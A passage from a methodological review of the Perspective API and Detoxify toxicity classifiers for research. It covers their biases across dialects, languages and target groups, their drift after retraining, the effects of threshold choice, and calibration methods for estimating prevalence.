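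When Fortune (2019) covered the research on racial bias, a Jigsaw representative acknowledged that Perspective was susceptible to bias but did not say where its raters came from. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann and colleagues say Perspective flags African-American English too often, and that outsiders can't tell whether the raters, their instructions or the choice of texts caused this, because Jigsaw never documented the raters. The 2024 audit still found this over-flagging, though dialect explained only 5% of the false positives in that audit.

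### Swearing, slurs and quoted abuse

Friendly swearing is the best-documented cause of high toxicity scores for harmless comments. Kumar and colleagues examined comments that scored high on Perspective but their raters found harmless. Of these, 82% were cases of profanity, including one that began "Damn cultural colloquialisms". Another 4% were affectionate insults, such as a fond remark about someone's stupid tongue.

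After Jigsaw announced its newer model, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, wrote 18 harmless sentences containing swearwords, and Perspective still rated all 18 toxic. They also cite an earlier test in which adding one swearword to "You are great" raised the score from 0.03 to 0.82.

Detoxify has the same weakness. Its documentation, as quoted in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, warns that it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author" and mentions bias against "already vulnerable minority groups". Researchers who use the "unbiased" version therefore still need to check it on the groups in their study.

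Researchers studying hatred of a group can avoid many of these errors by using Perspective's identity-attack attribute. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tested that attribute in December 2020 on 3,728 short sentences, including harmless ones written to closely resemble hateful ones. Five people checked each sentence's label. The table shows how often Perspective scored a sentence at 50% or more.

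| Kind of sentence | Example | Hateful? | Flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open hatred | "I hate [group]" | Yes | 99% |
| Implicit derogation | "[Group] belong in a zoo" | Yes | 85% |
| Slur used hatefully | "You are just a [slur] to me" | Yes | 66% |
| Harmless profanity | Swearing about lost keys | No | 2% |
| Neutral statement | "I live with two [group]" | No | 16% |
| Positive statement | "I love [group]" | No | 46% |
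| Reclaimed slur | A group member's friendly use of the word | No | 72% |
| Criticism that quotes hate | "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful" | No | 84% |
| Rejection of hate | "No [group] deserves to die" | No | 96% |

The attribute handled profanity almost perfectly but failed on sentences that use the words of an attack without attacking anyone. It even flagged reclaimed slurs slightly more often than hateful ones, although the two sets contained different mixes of slurs. It flagged all 51 friendly uses of a racial slur and two anti-gay slurs, but only three of the 15 friendly uses of "queer".

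A model that relies on cues can't easily distinguish a slur used between friends from one aimed at a stranger. *Lost in Moderation* cites Dias Oliva and colleagues (2021), who found that Perspective systematically over-flagged LGBTQ communities. A high average score in such a community may reflect in-group humour instead of hostility.

Toxicity scorers wrongly rate counterspeech as toxic for a similar reason, as in the posts about antisemitism that Mihaljević and Steffen studied. A post that quotes abuse to condemn it repeats all the cues of the abuse and may add only a few words of condemnation. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* cites Gligorić and colleagues (2024) for the same error.

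Röttger and colleagues chose their harmless sentences to be difficult, so 84% is not the error rate for counterspeech in general. The figures in the table also come from a model older than the one Jigsaw launched in December 2021. No later test in the same format shows whether Perspective still flags nearly every rejection of hate. In the 2024 audit, counterspeech made up 9% of Perspective's false positives and negated statements 5%, which shows only that the problem persisted in some form.

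Factual descriptions of grim subjects can also score high. According to the AI Incident Database, the team that studied incivility on television news also ran 2,671 words from the transcripts through Perspective, which tended to score "die", "kill" and "shooting" as uncivil, along with identity words such as "Muslim" and "feminist". An outlet that reports more on violence could therefore score as less civil than its rivals without being rude.

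### Abuse in polite language

Abuse without the usual cues tends to get a low score. Perspective gave "Boys are better at math than girls, it's just a fact" a score of 0.25, and it gave 0.36 to a sentence telling someone that people of their race were not allowed in a forum. Both sentences come from SASS (Selected Adversarial SemanticS), 250 examples that Piedras and colleagues wrote to expose such failures. Eight of its ten categories cover abuse such as stereotyping, blackmail, sarcasm and sexual harassment.

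Perspective found only about nine of the 181 examples that the team considered toxic, but the team designed the test to produce this result. For each category, it selected 15 examples that Perspective had scored below 0.5, then wrote ten more using what it had learned. Without the pre-selected examples, Perspective still found at most about 15% of the toxic ones, but these were also hard because the team wrote them with Perspective's weaknesses in mind.

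The labels are also disputable, because they average the ratings of the three people who wrote the examples. One sentence in the misogyny category calls it weird that a woman is taller than her husband. Many readers would find that tactless but be unlikely to leave a discussion over it.

The gap between Perspective and GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, depends heavily on the choice of test examples. On SASS, GPT-3 had an F1 of 0.61 when given a few sample answers, while Perspective had 0.08. On 1,000 random examples from an existing hate speech benchmark, GPT-3 had 0.52 and Perspective had 0.48. SASS is good evidence that particular failures exist, but it can't show how common they are.

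Kumar and colleagues found that, among real comments that raters considered toxic but that scored low, 39% were attacks on an identity, 17% were political attacks and only 9% were threats. A study that used these scores to measure political hostility would therefore miss some political attacks.

The 2024 audit is the strongest evidence that the problem continued, because it found that Perspective missed three-quarters of the hateful ToxiGen texts, the worst result of the five services. The SHAP analysis showed that words such as "lucky", "protect" and "greatest" helped to lower the scores of hateful sentences. Deliberate misspelling can also lower a score.

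Perspective found 85% of the implicitly hateful sentences in HateCheck but only a quarter of the hateful texts in ToxiGen. One likely reason is that the HateCheck sentences always name the group. "[Group] belong in a zoo" has no swearword, but it puts an identity word next to an insult. Many ToxiGen texts don't name the group directly. One ties a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin, and a reader has to know what melanin is to recognise the racism. Perspective's sensitivity to identity words, which leads it to flag "I love [group]", may also have helped it detect the implicit hate in HateCheck.

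The scores had an AUC of 0.83 on ToxiGen, so hateful texts usually scored higher than harmless ones, but most hateful texts still scored below 0.5. A lower threshold would catch more of them but would also flag more harmless texts elsewhere.

Atil and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.20 for Perspective because it worked best on a separate sample, then tested it on 982 texts, 47% of which were toxic. Perspective flagged 77% of the toxic texts (recall of 0.77) but also about 75% of the harmless ones, so its precision was only 0.48. Its F1 score was 0.59, lower than the 0.64 that flagging every text would have achieved.

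GPT-4o reached 0.77 on the same texts without any training on them, so the task was possible. Perspective's poor result is puzzling because its scores separated hateful from harmless texts fairly well in the audit, which drew on two of the same source collections. The new labels, which also cover sexual harassment and stereotypes, may explain part of the difference.

### What raters see when they read the conversation

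More context would make several of these errors easier to avoid. Knowing who is speaking helps to identify a reclaimed slur, and the preceding comment often shows whether a remark is sarcastic. Perspective scores comments without this information, and its raters did not have it either.

In *Toxicity Detection: Does Context Really Matter?*, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2020) tested whether raters judge a comment differently when they also see the preceding one. The context made some comments seem more toxic and others less. In one experiment, about 5% of comments got the opposite label.

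Changing 5% of labels matters more when toxicity is rare. Suppose raters label 100 of 1,000 comments toxic without context, and that seeing the context changes 50 labels, half in each direction. The prevalence stays at 10%, so an estimate of how common toxicity is would not change. But a quarter of the comments labeled toxic would be different, which could change any finding about who writes toxic comments or who replies to them.

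Pavlopoulos and colleagues also gave several classifiers the preceding comment and found no evidence that it improved them. *Lost in Moderation* cites other research in which context did help. Xenos and colleagues (2021), in *Context Sensitivity Estimation in Toxicity Detection*, suggest that the findings conflict because comments whose toxicity depends on context are rare in the usual datasets. Models therefore have little opportunity to learn from them, and handling them well would barely improve a model's average accuracy.

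To study the effect of missing context, Xenos and colleagues released 10,000 comments with two sets of labels, one from raters who saw the previous comment and one from raters who didn't. Social scientists who study arguments between users can do the same on a small scale by showing their coders the thread. If the coders see only isolated comments, researchers can't detect the errors that missing context causes.

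### Errors that depend on the target

Perspective's accuracy in HateCheck was similar for sentences about each of seven groups, including women, Muslims and immigrants, ranging from 79.6% to 80.8%. But Röttger and colleagues had put every group into the same template sentences. People abuse different groups in different ways, so a scorer's accuracy on real messages can still vary by group.

The 2024 audit found such unevenness, but the pattern changed from one collection to the next. Hartmann and colleagues measured it with a version of AUC that mixes texts about one group with texts from the whole collection. For texts about Latino people, Perspective scored 0.98 on Civil Comments, its best result there, though this was based on only 130 texts. On ToxiGen it scored 0.72 for the same group, its worst result there. For texts about women, it scored 0.94 on Civil Comments and 0.90 on ToxiGen.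 A researcher therefore can't take a group's error rate from a published test and use it to correct results from another platform.

*An Evaluation of the Google Perspective API by Race and Gender* (Nakka, 2025) is the most relevant test for research on politicians. It used one million tweets from January 2021 directed at state legislators in all 50 US states. Perspective predicted toxicity towards men better than toxicity towards women. It also performed better for some races than for others.

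The gender gap may arise because women receive more abuse of a kind that Perspective tends to miss. The sexual harassment examples in SASS averaged 0.22 on Perspective and 0.80 in human ratings.

A scorer that is less accurate for women can either overstate or understate the abuse they receive. If it flags more harmless tweets to women, they can appear to receive more abuse than men even when they don't. If it misses more abuse of women, it can understate how much they receive. For example, if 10% of tweets to each group are toxic and the false-positive rate is 5% for both, a scorer with a recall of 80% for men and 60% for women would flag 12.5% of tweets to men but only 10.5% of tweets to women. To know the direction of the error, a researcher needs the false-positive rate and recall for each gender, measured on tweets from the study.

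## Comparing scores across languages and over time

The gender comparison in the last example went wrong because the scorer treated two groups of tweets differently. Comparisons between countries or years carry the same risk, since a change of language or model version can shift every score for a country or year.

### What a fair comparison requires

A comparison of scores is sound only if equally toxic texts get equal scores in every group, apart from random error. Psychologists call this property measurement invariance, and they test for it before they compare questionnaire results from two countries. A simple model shows what happens without it. In each group, let

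average score = *a* + *b* × average toxicity,

where average toxicity is what ideal human labels would give, *a* is an offset that moves every score by the same amount, and *b* is how strongly scores respond to toxicity. Invariance requires the same *a* and the same *b* in every group.

Suppose German and Italian tweets both have an average toxicity of 0.05 and *b* is 1 in both languages, but *a* is 0 for Italian and 0.085 for German. The average scores are then 0.05 for Italy and 0.135 for Germany, and a researcher would report that German tweets are nearly three times as toxic. The offset *a* doesn't affect a study of change within each country, because it cancels out when one year's average is subtracted from another's. Subtraction doesn't remove a difference in *b*, so if *b* were 2 for German, the same real increase would look twice as large in Germany as in Italy.

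### Inflated scores for German

The offset of 0.085 in that example is a real estimate. Nogara and colleagues scored 2.7 million tweets posted in 11 European countries between 2018 and 2021, and another 2.7 million German and Italian tweets about COVID-19 vaccines. These were the median toxicity scores:

| Texts compared | German | Other |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tweets from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and from the other eight countries | 0.075 | 0.023 |
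| Vaccine tweets in German and in Italian | 0.132 | 0.026 |
| Average score per user, vaccine tweets in German and in Italian | 0.212 | 0.048 |
| German vaccine tweets and their English translations | 0.132 | 0.012 |

When Nogara and colleagues machine-translated the German tweets about vaccines into English and scored the translations, most of the measured toxicity disappeared. This suggests that ruder German speakers don't account for most of it. In a random sample of 10,000 tweets, the German original typically scored 0.085 higher than its translation. Italian originals scored about the same as their translations.

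However, machine translation can itself lower scores. Kobellarz and Silva (2022), in *Should We Translate?*, found that translating comments from two Brazilian news sites into English reduced the scores of highly toxic comments in particular. A translation program that replaces German swearwords with milder English ones would produce the pattern in the table even without any bias in Perspective.

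Nogara and colleagues also translated 10,000 Italian tweets into both German and English, so that both sides of the comparison were translations. The German versions again scored higher. This was the cleanest check they ran, but they report no figures for it. They also scored summaries of 12,279 Wikipedia articles that exist in both German and English. Encyclopedia entries contain hardly any abuse, yet the German summaries scored significantly higher than the English ones.

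The German scores also spiked at a handful of values that recurred to eight decimal places. The ten most common made up more than 10% of all scores from German-speaking countries. Nogara and colleagues couldn't find the cause. The spikes appeared in tweets with and without letters such as "ä" but not in Swedish tweets, and two classifiers couldn't predict from a tweet's words whether it would get one of the recurring scores. The spikes suggest a fault in the model, but nobody outside Jigsaw could examine it.

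The gap between a German tweet's score and its English translation's score was larger for tweets with high German scores (correlation 0.9), so subtracting 0.085 from every German score wouldn't solve the problem. Part of that correlation is arithmetic, since most translations scored close to zero, so the gap nearly equals the German score. But a gap that grows with the score causes the most error at the thresholds researchers and moderators use. At a threshold of 0.7, a platform would remove about ten times as many tweets in German as in English translation. Across all the thresholds tested, the median increase was 430%, or more than five times as many removals.

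Some published comparisons may contain this error. Nogara and colleagues cite Hoseini and colleagues (2023), who found German and Portuguese Telegram messages about the QAnon conspiracy theory more toxic than English ones. A difference in Perspective scores is poor evidence that the German messages were more toxic, although they may have been.

### Errors in both directions

Perspective can also score unfamiliar abuse far too low. In *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021) found that "…, let it go!" scored 0.10 with a Hindi term of abuse in the gap and 0.97 with the equivalent English swearword. The rest of the sentence was English, so this tests the mixed language common on Indian social media, not Hindi. Identity words raised scores too much, as they do in American English. "You are a Tamilian!" scored 0.74, while "You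 are a Californian!" scored 0.17. A study comparing English-language tweets from India and the United States would therefore contain errors in both directions, and the scores alone don't show which is larger.

Ghosh and colleagues searched 73 million tweets from seven countries for words that shift Perspective's scores, then recruited 25 raters in each country to judge how offensive the words were. The group of words that included "muslim" and "feminist" raised the scores, but Indian raters found it no more offensive than words that barely affected them. Nigerian raters did find the corresponding group more offensive. This complicates the idea of invariance, because whether two texts are equally toxic depends on who judges them, so a study of two countries needs raters from both.

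The most striking mismatch between languages is in Portuguese. Roy, Suresh and colleagues, in *Investigating the Effect of Machine-Translation on Automated Classification of Toxic Comments*, tested Perspective on Wikipedia comments in five languages, first in the original and then in English translation. Their accuracy, precision and recall figures imply these shares:

| Language | Toxic by human labels | Flagged in the original | Flagged in English translation |
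| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish | 45% | 27% | 36% |
| French | 37% | 20% | 30% |
| Russian | 32% | 13% | 28% |
| Italian | 27% | 18% | 27% |
| Portuguese | 22% | 64% | 26% |

The Portuguese comments were the least toxic of the five sets according to the human labels, but by far the most toxic according to Perspective's flags. Perspective flagged 98.5% of the toxic Portuguese comments, but only about a third of its flags were correct. In Russian, it missed 62% of the toxic comments, but 92% of its flags were correct.

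After translation into English, the scores ranked the five languages in the same order as the human labels. This supports translating everything before a comparison, although Kobellarz and Silva advise keeping the original language even for comparisons. Translation lets one English model score all the texts, but it loses some of the abuse, and it shrank the real gap between Spanish and Portuguese from 23 percentage points to 10. With only five languages from one website, the matching order may be partly luck. Researchers considering translation can score a labelled sample both ways and see which version matches the labels better.

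In *A Change in Perspective*, Buzelin, Aquino and colleagues (2024) tested Perspective on one collection of Portuguese tweets and one of English tweets, sampled so that both had the same share of positive labels. Its AUC was 0.94 in English and 0.74 in Portuguese. The threshold with the best F1 was 0.59 in English and 0.48 in Portuguese, so no single threshold would have been best for both. Perspective missed about 60% of the positive Portuguese tweets in this test, whereas Roy and colleagues had found that it missed almost none.

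Some of the AUC gap may come from the labels. In the original English collection, 87% of tweets had a positive label, compared with 21% in the Portuguese one. This suggests that the English labels cover much ordinary rudeness, which Perspective detects more easily than hate speech. Still, Buzelin and colleagues trained a Portuguese model that exceeded Perspective's AUC with only 100 labelled tweets. For a single-language study, a small labelled sample may be more useful than a well-known scorer.

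Checking scores against human labels in one language doesn't show that they are accurate in others. Shafin and Ahmed compared state influence campaigns from 18 countries and regions, and reported that the share of toxic posts ranged from 0.25% for Armenia to 5.28% for Russia. However, their 500 hand-labelled posts were all in English. They acknowledge this and cite the German bias as a possible source of error. They also had to drop posts in languages that Perspective doesn't support, so their figure for Iran excludes any posts in Persian, the country's main language.

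### A scorer that changes between studies

Jigsaw sometimes retrained Perspective without announcing it. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on unchanged text. In February 2023 they rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 English sentences split into openings ("prompts") and continuations for testing language models. Its creators had scored the text by September 2020.

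The number of prompts scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Pozzobon and colleagues call this a 49% reduction, though the two counts give 46%. The average prompt score fell from 0.29 to 0.19. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way.

Many of the score changes were improvements. The older model gave 0.87 to a sentence about Semen Padang Football Club, an Indonesian team, and the newer one gave it 0.01. The score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. Most of the largest increases were for swearwords in unusual spellings or compounds, which the older model had missed. Although retraining made Perspective better at identifying toxicity, scores from the older and newer models are not comparable.

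The drop would probably be smaller in an ordinary collection of posts. RealToxicityPrompts took a quarter of its sentences from each quarter of the score range, so it contains an unusually large share of high-scoring text, including the older model's false alarms. If the same rates of correction applied to a million posts of which the older model flagged 2%, about 46% of the 20,000 flags would disappear, while 0.3% of the 980,000 unflagged posts, or about 2,900, would gain one. The total would fall by about 31%, still enough to ruin a comparison.

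Rescoring also changed the ranking in HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a public benchmark that ranked 37 language models partly by how often they produced toxic text. HELM scored each model's output when the model was added. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the outputs in April 2023, when HELM had been running for only about six months. The share of toxic output changed for 13 models, and 24 models moved in the ranking. One OpenAI model went from 35th to 23rd, where first place is the least toxic, although its text had not changed.

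### How retraining can look like a social trend

Imagine a project that scores each year's posts in the year they appear. The change it reports has two parts:

reported change = real change + drift.

Drift is the new version's average score for the old posts minus the old version's average for the same posts. In RealToxicityPrompts it was −0.10. A project with that drift and no real change would report that toxicity had fallen by a third, and might well attribute the fall to a new moderation policy. Drift can also hide a real increase. For comparison, the entire ten-year rise that Frimer and colleagues found in congressional tweets was 0.027.

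Studies of narrower attributes face a greater risk. Pozzobon and colleagues measured how far scores would have to move, on average, to turn the old distribution into the new one. The distance was 0.097 for toxicity, 0.153 for severe toxicity and 0.189 for threat. A series on threats against politicians would be especially hard to interpret if it were scored year by year.

Scoring all the posts within a few days or weeks removes nearly all of this problem, provided Jigsaw doesn't update the model during that time. Researchers should still collect and store posts as they appear, because a collection made years later will miss those that moderators or authors have deleted, which were probably nastier than average.

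For series that must run continuously, Pozzobon and colleagues suggest a control set, a fixed sample of text that researchers rescore whenever new material comes in. If the control scores move, the scorer has changed. Subtracting that movement from the new results is only a rough correction, because retraining lowered the scores of foreign names and raised those of disguised swearwords. Researchers couldn't use a control set of news comments to work out the right correction for teenagers' slang.

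Scoring all posts in one period doesn't remove the effect of changes in language. People invent new insults, old ones lose their force, and users who want to avoid moderation adopt coded words. Melo and Figueredo, in *O que torna uma frase tóxica?*, compared Perspective and Detoxify in English and Portuguese and found that neither had kept up with the changing language of social media. If a model detects the abusive language of 2018 better than that of 2024, its recall falls over the period and toxicity seems to decline. Measurement invariance has to hold between years as well as between countries, and the only direct test is to have people label posts from each period.

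### What the closure makes impossible

Perspective's scores will stop changing when it closes on 31 December 2026, but a team that scored its posts in several batches will no longer be able to rescore them all under one version. Other teams won't be able to check the first team's scores or test how preparing the text differently would have changed them. Researchers also won't be able to test for a newly suspected bias by changing one word in a sentence, as Ghosh and colleagues did.

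Stored scores remain partly useful. If a team kept its posts and scores, coders can still label a sample in 2027 and estimate how often the scores were wrong. Other researchers can also reanalyse the scores, for example with a different threshold.

Perspective scores won't be available after December 2026, and simply switching to another scorer would produce a break in a series. In the five million political tweets that Habibi and colleagues scored, Perspective averaged 0.19 and Detoxify 0.11, so switching from Perspective to Detoxify would lower the average by 42% even if the posts hadn't changed. Teams that still have access to Perspective can score a sample of recent posts with both tools before it closes and use those scores to link the two parts of the series. The link is reliable only for posts like those in the sample, so a series covering several languages needs a sample from each.

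### The archive of scores

To preserve a record of Perspective's scores, Hartmann and colleagues scored 77 public datasets between 22 May and 28 August 2026 and released the results with *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*. The archive has scores for 5.9 million texts on six attributes: toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat. Scoring failed for another 265,000 texts, mostly because Perspective doesn't support their languages. Since Perspective doesn't report its version, each record includes the time of the query instead.

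The archive contains identifiers and scores but no texts. Researchers have to download the original dataset and match the records to see which text a score refers to. Leaving out the texts complies with the original licences and avoids spreading abusive text again, but some social media posts may no longer be available.

Many of the datasets come with human labels, which makes the archive useful for studying Perspective's errors. It includes the 3,728 HateCheck sentences, so anyone can check whether Perspective still flags nearly every rejection of hate, as it did in December 2020. It also includes RealToxicityPrompts, which adds a third set of scores to those from 2020 and 2023. Researchers could use the more than 50,000 labelled German texts to check whether the German bias lasted until 2026. Developers of a new scorer can run it on the same texts to see where it differs from Perspective,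 and the human labels help to show which is right.

The archive is much less useful for checking social-science findings. Hartmann and colleagues link only three of the 77 datasets to studies that used Perspective to measure online discourse, and those three contain about 15,000 of the 6.2 million records. The scores also come from the version or versions running in summer 2026, so researchers can't use them to determine what Perspective would have returned for the same text in 2019. Hartmann and colleagues recommend the archive only as a fixed reference for historical comparison. They have also asked Jigsaw to release the models for each language, which would let researchers rescore text again, at least with the released versions.

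### Detoxify as a fixed instrument

Detoxify doesn't have the drift problem, because a researcher who keeps the model file can score old and new posts with the same model. Hosted replacements for Perspective may have the same problem it did. Hartmann and colleagues note that OpenAI offers its moderation model under a name that always points to the latest version, so the model behind that name can change, as Perspective's did.

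A fixed model also goes out of date. Detoxify dates from 2020, so its training comments are at least six years old and include none of the insults invented since then. Its recall will probably fall as those insults become more common. A long series scored with Detoxify therefore needs fresh human labels every few years.

Detoxify's multilingual model covers far fewer languages than Perspective. It includes Turkish, which Perspective lacks, but not German, Arabic, Hindi or Chinese. It will still score a German tweet, although its training data included no labeled German text. Even among its seven supported languages, comparisons between countries need a check like the one Roy and colleagues ran, because a model that never changes can still consistently score equally toxic text higher in one language than in another.

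## What the choice of threshold does to results

The number of posts counted as toxic depends on the threshold, even when the language, year and model are fixed. Hua, Naaman and Ristenpart (2020), in *Characterizing Twitter Users Who Engage in Adversarial Interactions against Political Candidates*, used Perspective to score 1.2 million replies to candidates in the 2018 US House elections. At a threshold of 0.5, 28% of the replies counted as toxic, compared with 14% at 0.7 and 4% at 0.9.

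### Thresholds in use

Published thresholds mostly lie between 0.5 and 0.9, with no settled convention. Nogara and colleagues put the usual range at 0.5 to 0.7, while Habibi and colleagues call 0.8 the commonly used threshold. According to Hartmann and colleagues, authors often don't report the threshold they used.

Studies usually use 0.5 because earlier studies did. *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026), which scored 10,845 Reddit comments from threads about technology-facilitated abuse, adopts 0.5 "following prior work". Arhin and colleagues adopted it "for the purpose of this study". The scores must be calibrated to the collection for 0.5 to be the point where a text becomes more likely to be toxic than not. In *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, Wu and Resnick (2024) found that fewer than half of the news comments with a Perspective score of 0.5 were toxic according to their human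 labels.

Two studies with the same threshold can also differ in which scores they apply it to. Under Shafin and Ahmed's any-attribute rule, a post that scored 0.45 for toxicity and 0.55 for insult counted as toxic. A study that used only the toxicity score would not have counted it as toxic. *Digital Guardians* (2025), a test on reader comments from German newspapers, applies the same rule to hate speech.

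Jigsaw advised social scientists to experiment with thresholds of 0.7 or 0.9, as moderators do. In the notes that ModsysML reproduces, Jigsaw told machine-learning researchers who filter training text to use higher thresholds, 0.9 or 0.95, because low ones "increase the potential for bias". That reason seems to apply to social scientists too, since a low threshold that flags harmless posts about gay people is as bad for a study of online abuse as for a training set.

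Moderators don't share a single threshold that researchers could copy. The Coral Project's *talk-plugin-toxic-comments*, an add-on for comment sections, rejects comments that score above 0.8 by default, but publishers can change the threshold. A reply on Detoxify's GitHub page calls 0.7 "a good starting point", depending on the user's tolerance for each kind of error.

*Toxicity Begets Toxicity* (2025), a study of political podcasts, took its threshold of 0.7 from the Perspective documentation's advice on supporting human moderators. In ModsysML's copy of that passage, 0.7 appears only as the top of the range in which the model is uncertain. To check the choice, the podcast team compared Perspective with two other models, which agreed with it on nearly 93% of the cases that scored above 0.7, and had human annotators judge the segments at the centre of toxic exchanges. This is decent evidence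 that most of the flags were right. But checking flagged speech can't reveal toxic speech that scored 0.6, and the same checks would probably have supported a threshold of 0.8 or 0.9 just as well.

A few researchers choose the threshold using their own labelled posts. *Political Elites in the Attention Economy* chose 0.82 for Detoxify this way. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, used true-positive rates and F1 to choose 0.2 for Perspective's scores of Hindi posts on an Indian video platform. These thresholds differ enough to give researchers good reason not to borrow one from a study of other text.

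### How Hua and colleagues chose 0.7

The best-documented argument for 0.7 comes from Hua, Ristenpart and Naaman (2020), in *Towards Measuring Adversarial Twitter Interactions against Candidates in the US Midterm Elections*. They were looking for "adversarial" tweets, meaning ones intended to hurt, embarrass or humiliate someone. From 1.7 million tweets involving House candidates, they drew ten from each tenth of Perspective's score range, and annotators judged 44 of the 100 adversarial. At a threshold of 0.7, precision was 90% and recall 61%, for an F1 of 0.73. Those figures imply this table:

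| | Adversarial | Not adversarial | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score above 0.7 | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Score of 0.7 or below | 17 | 53 | 70 |
| Total | 44 | 56 | 100 |

Sampling tweets evenly across the range of scores is a sensible way to look for a threshold, because every part of the range gets some labels. But scores in real collections aren't spread evenly. In the sample, 30% of tweets scored above 0.7, compared with 14% of the replies to candidates.

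This difference has little effect on precision. Replies scoring above 0.7 were spread fairly evenly over the top three bands, as in the sample, so the mix of flagged tweets was about the same. When Hua and colleagues labelled seven more sets of 100 flagged tweets, an average of 95% were adversarial.

Recall probably doesn't survive it. If 17 in 70 of the replies scoring 0.7 or below were adversarial, as in the sample, recall among the replies would be

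(0.14 × 0.90) / (0.14 × 0.90 + 0.86 × 17/70) = 0.38.

That may be too pessimistic, since the adversarial tweets that Perspective missed probably scored just under 0.7, where replies are scarcer. But even if all 17 had scored between 0.5 and 0.7, recall would be only 51%. The sample is also small, with 95% intervals of 74% to 97% for precision and 47% to 74% for recall.

Hua and colleagues chose 0.7 for high precision, which not every study needs. They also tried VADER, which rates how positive or negative a text is. At its best threshold, VADER had an F1 of 0.72, almost the same as Perspective's, but with a precision of 66% and a recall of 78%. Researchers who want to find as many attacks as possible for coders to read might prefer that trade-off. Hartmann and colleagues object more generally that thresholds like 0.7 were valid for particular datasets and tasks, but other researchers used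 them well beyond those.

Hua and colleagues also found that hostile replies to a candidate can be aimed at someone else, a problem no threshold could have solved. They read 100 flagged replies to Omar Navarro, a Republican candidate, and found that 91 were adversarial but only 18 were aimed at him. Many attacked his Democratic opponent, Maxine Waters. Counting every flag as abuse of Navarro would have overstated the abuse he received about fivefold, even though nearly all the flags were correct. Across all candidates, about three-quarters of flagged replies and just over half of flagged mentions attacked the candidate in question.

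### One collection at two thresholds

Take a collection of 100,000 posts, of which 5,000 are toxic by the human labels. All the figures in this example are invented.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True-positive rate | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| False-positive rate | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Toxic posts flagged | 4,500 | 2,500 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 7,600 | 950 |
| All posts flagged | 12,100 | 3,450 |
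| Measured prevalence | 12.1% | 3.45% |
| Precision | 37% | 72% |

The true prevalence is 5% in both columns. The estimate is more than twice that at the low threshold and almost a third too low at the high threshold. F1 is better at the high threshold (0.59 against 0.53), but a researcher who chose it for that reason would still report the wrong prevalence.

The threshold matters even more for studies that count whole threads. *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* records whether a thread contains at least one flagged comment. If errors are independent, a thread of ten harmless comments has a 57% chance of at least one false flag at the low threshold (1 − 0.92¹⁰) and a 10% chance at the high one (1 − 0.99¹⁰).

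If the researcher knows both error rates, the true prevalence follows from simple algebra. The flagged share is made up of toxic posts that the scorer catches and harmless posts that it flags by mistake:

flagged share = true-positive rate × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share).

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate).

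Both thresholds now give the right answer:

- Low: (0.121 − 0.08) / (0.90 − 0.08) = 0.05
- High: (0.0345 − 0.01) / (0.50 − 0.01) = 0.05

The correction assumes that the error rates measured on labelled posts also hold in the collection being studied. Suppose the new posts contain less friendly swearing, so that both false-positive rates are a quarter lower than in the labelled sample. The low threshold would then flag 10.2% of posts, which the formula would correct to 2.7%. The high threshold would flag 3.2%, which it would correct to 4.5%. If the error rates held, every threshold would give the same corrected figure apart from sampling error, so a larger disagreement suggests that they don't hold. Median sweep applies the correction at many thresholds and takes the median. Wu and Resnick note that it lacks a theoretical justification but has worked well on some datasets.

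Sampling error can be just as damaging. If the false-positive rate of 8% came from 200 harmless posts, its margin of error would be nearly four points either way, and the corrected prevalence could be anywhere from under 1% to about 9%. Without using a scorer, researchers could label 1,000 random posts and report the share that coders called toxic, which would give 5%, with an interval from 3.8% to 6.5%. Wu and Resnick therefore think a ready-made scorer is of limited use for one estimate from one collection, beyond helping to choose which posts to label. It becomes useful when researchers want estimates for further collections without new labels, but they must then assume that the error rates stay the same. That assumption is especially doubtful within conversations, where error rates can change from one reply to the next.

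The formula also assumes that the human labels are correct. *Using Off-the-Shelf Harmful Content Detection Models* (Schöpke-Gonzalez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that more elaborate corrections for misclassification depend on the same assumption, which is doubtful when the raters' definition is vague.

### What has to stay the same

A researcher can assume that a given score corresponds to the same percentage of toxic posts in both collections, instead of assuming stable error rates. If 30% of posts scoring 0.7 were toxic in the labelled collection, then 30% are assumed to be toxic in the new one. The researcher estimates prevalence by averaging these percentages over all the new posts, with no threshold. When prevalence differs between the collections, the two assumptions generally can't both hold.

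Wu and Resnick simulated what happens when a researcher picks the wrong one. They created collections of 20,000 texts, calibrated a strong and a weak scorer on up to 2,000 labelled texts, and estimated prevalence in a second collection.

| Scorer | What really stayed the same | True prevalence | Estimate assuming stable error rates | Estimate assuming stable score meanings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
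| Strong | Error rates | 60% | 60% | 53% |
| Weak | Error rates | 60% | 61% | 24% |
| Strong | Score meanings | 60% | 63% | 58% |
| Weak | Score meanings | 33% | 98% | 33% |

A wrong assumption changes the result little when the scorer is strong, but it can turn 33% into 98% when the scorer is weak. Perspective and Detoxify matched human ratings poorly on some social media text, so the rows for weak scorers are more worrying for many studies.

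The choice of assumption also mattered in real data. Wu and Resnick collected comments on the same news stories from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit in 2022 and calibrated Perspective on about 1,150 labelled comments from each platform. They estimated that 12.9% of comments were toxic on YouTube, 9.4% on Twitter and 7.8% on Reddit. Towards the end of the year, however, their estimates for Twitter were lower than for Reddit if they assumed stable error rates, but higher if they assumed stable score meanings. They lean towards stable score meanings, partly because the estimates based on that assumption barely moved when Perspective's model changed in May 2022.

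### How groups change order

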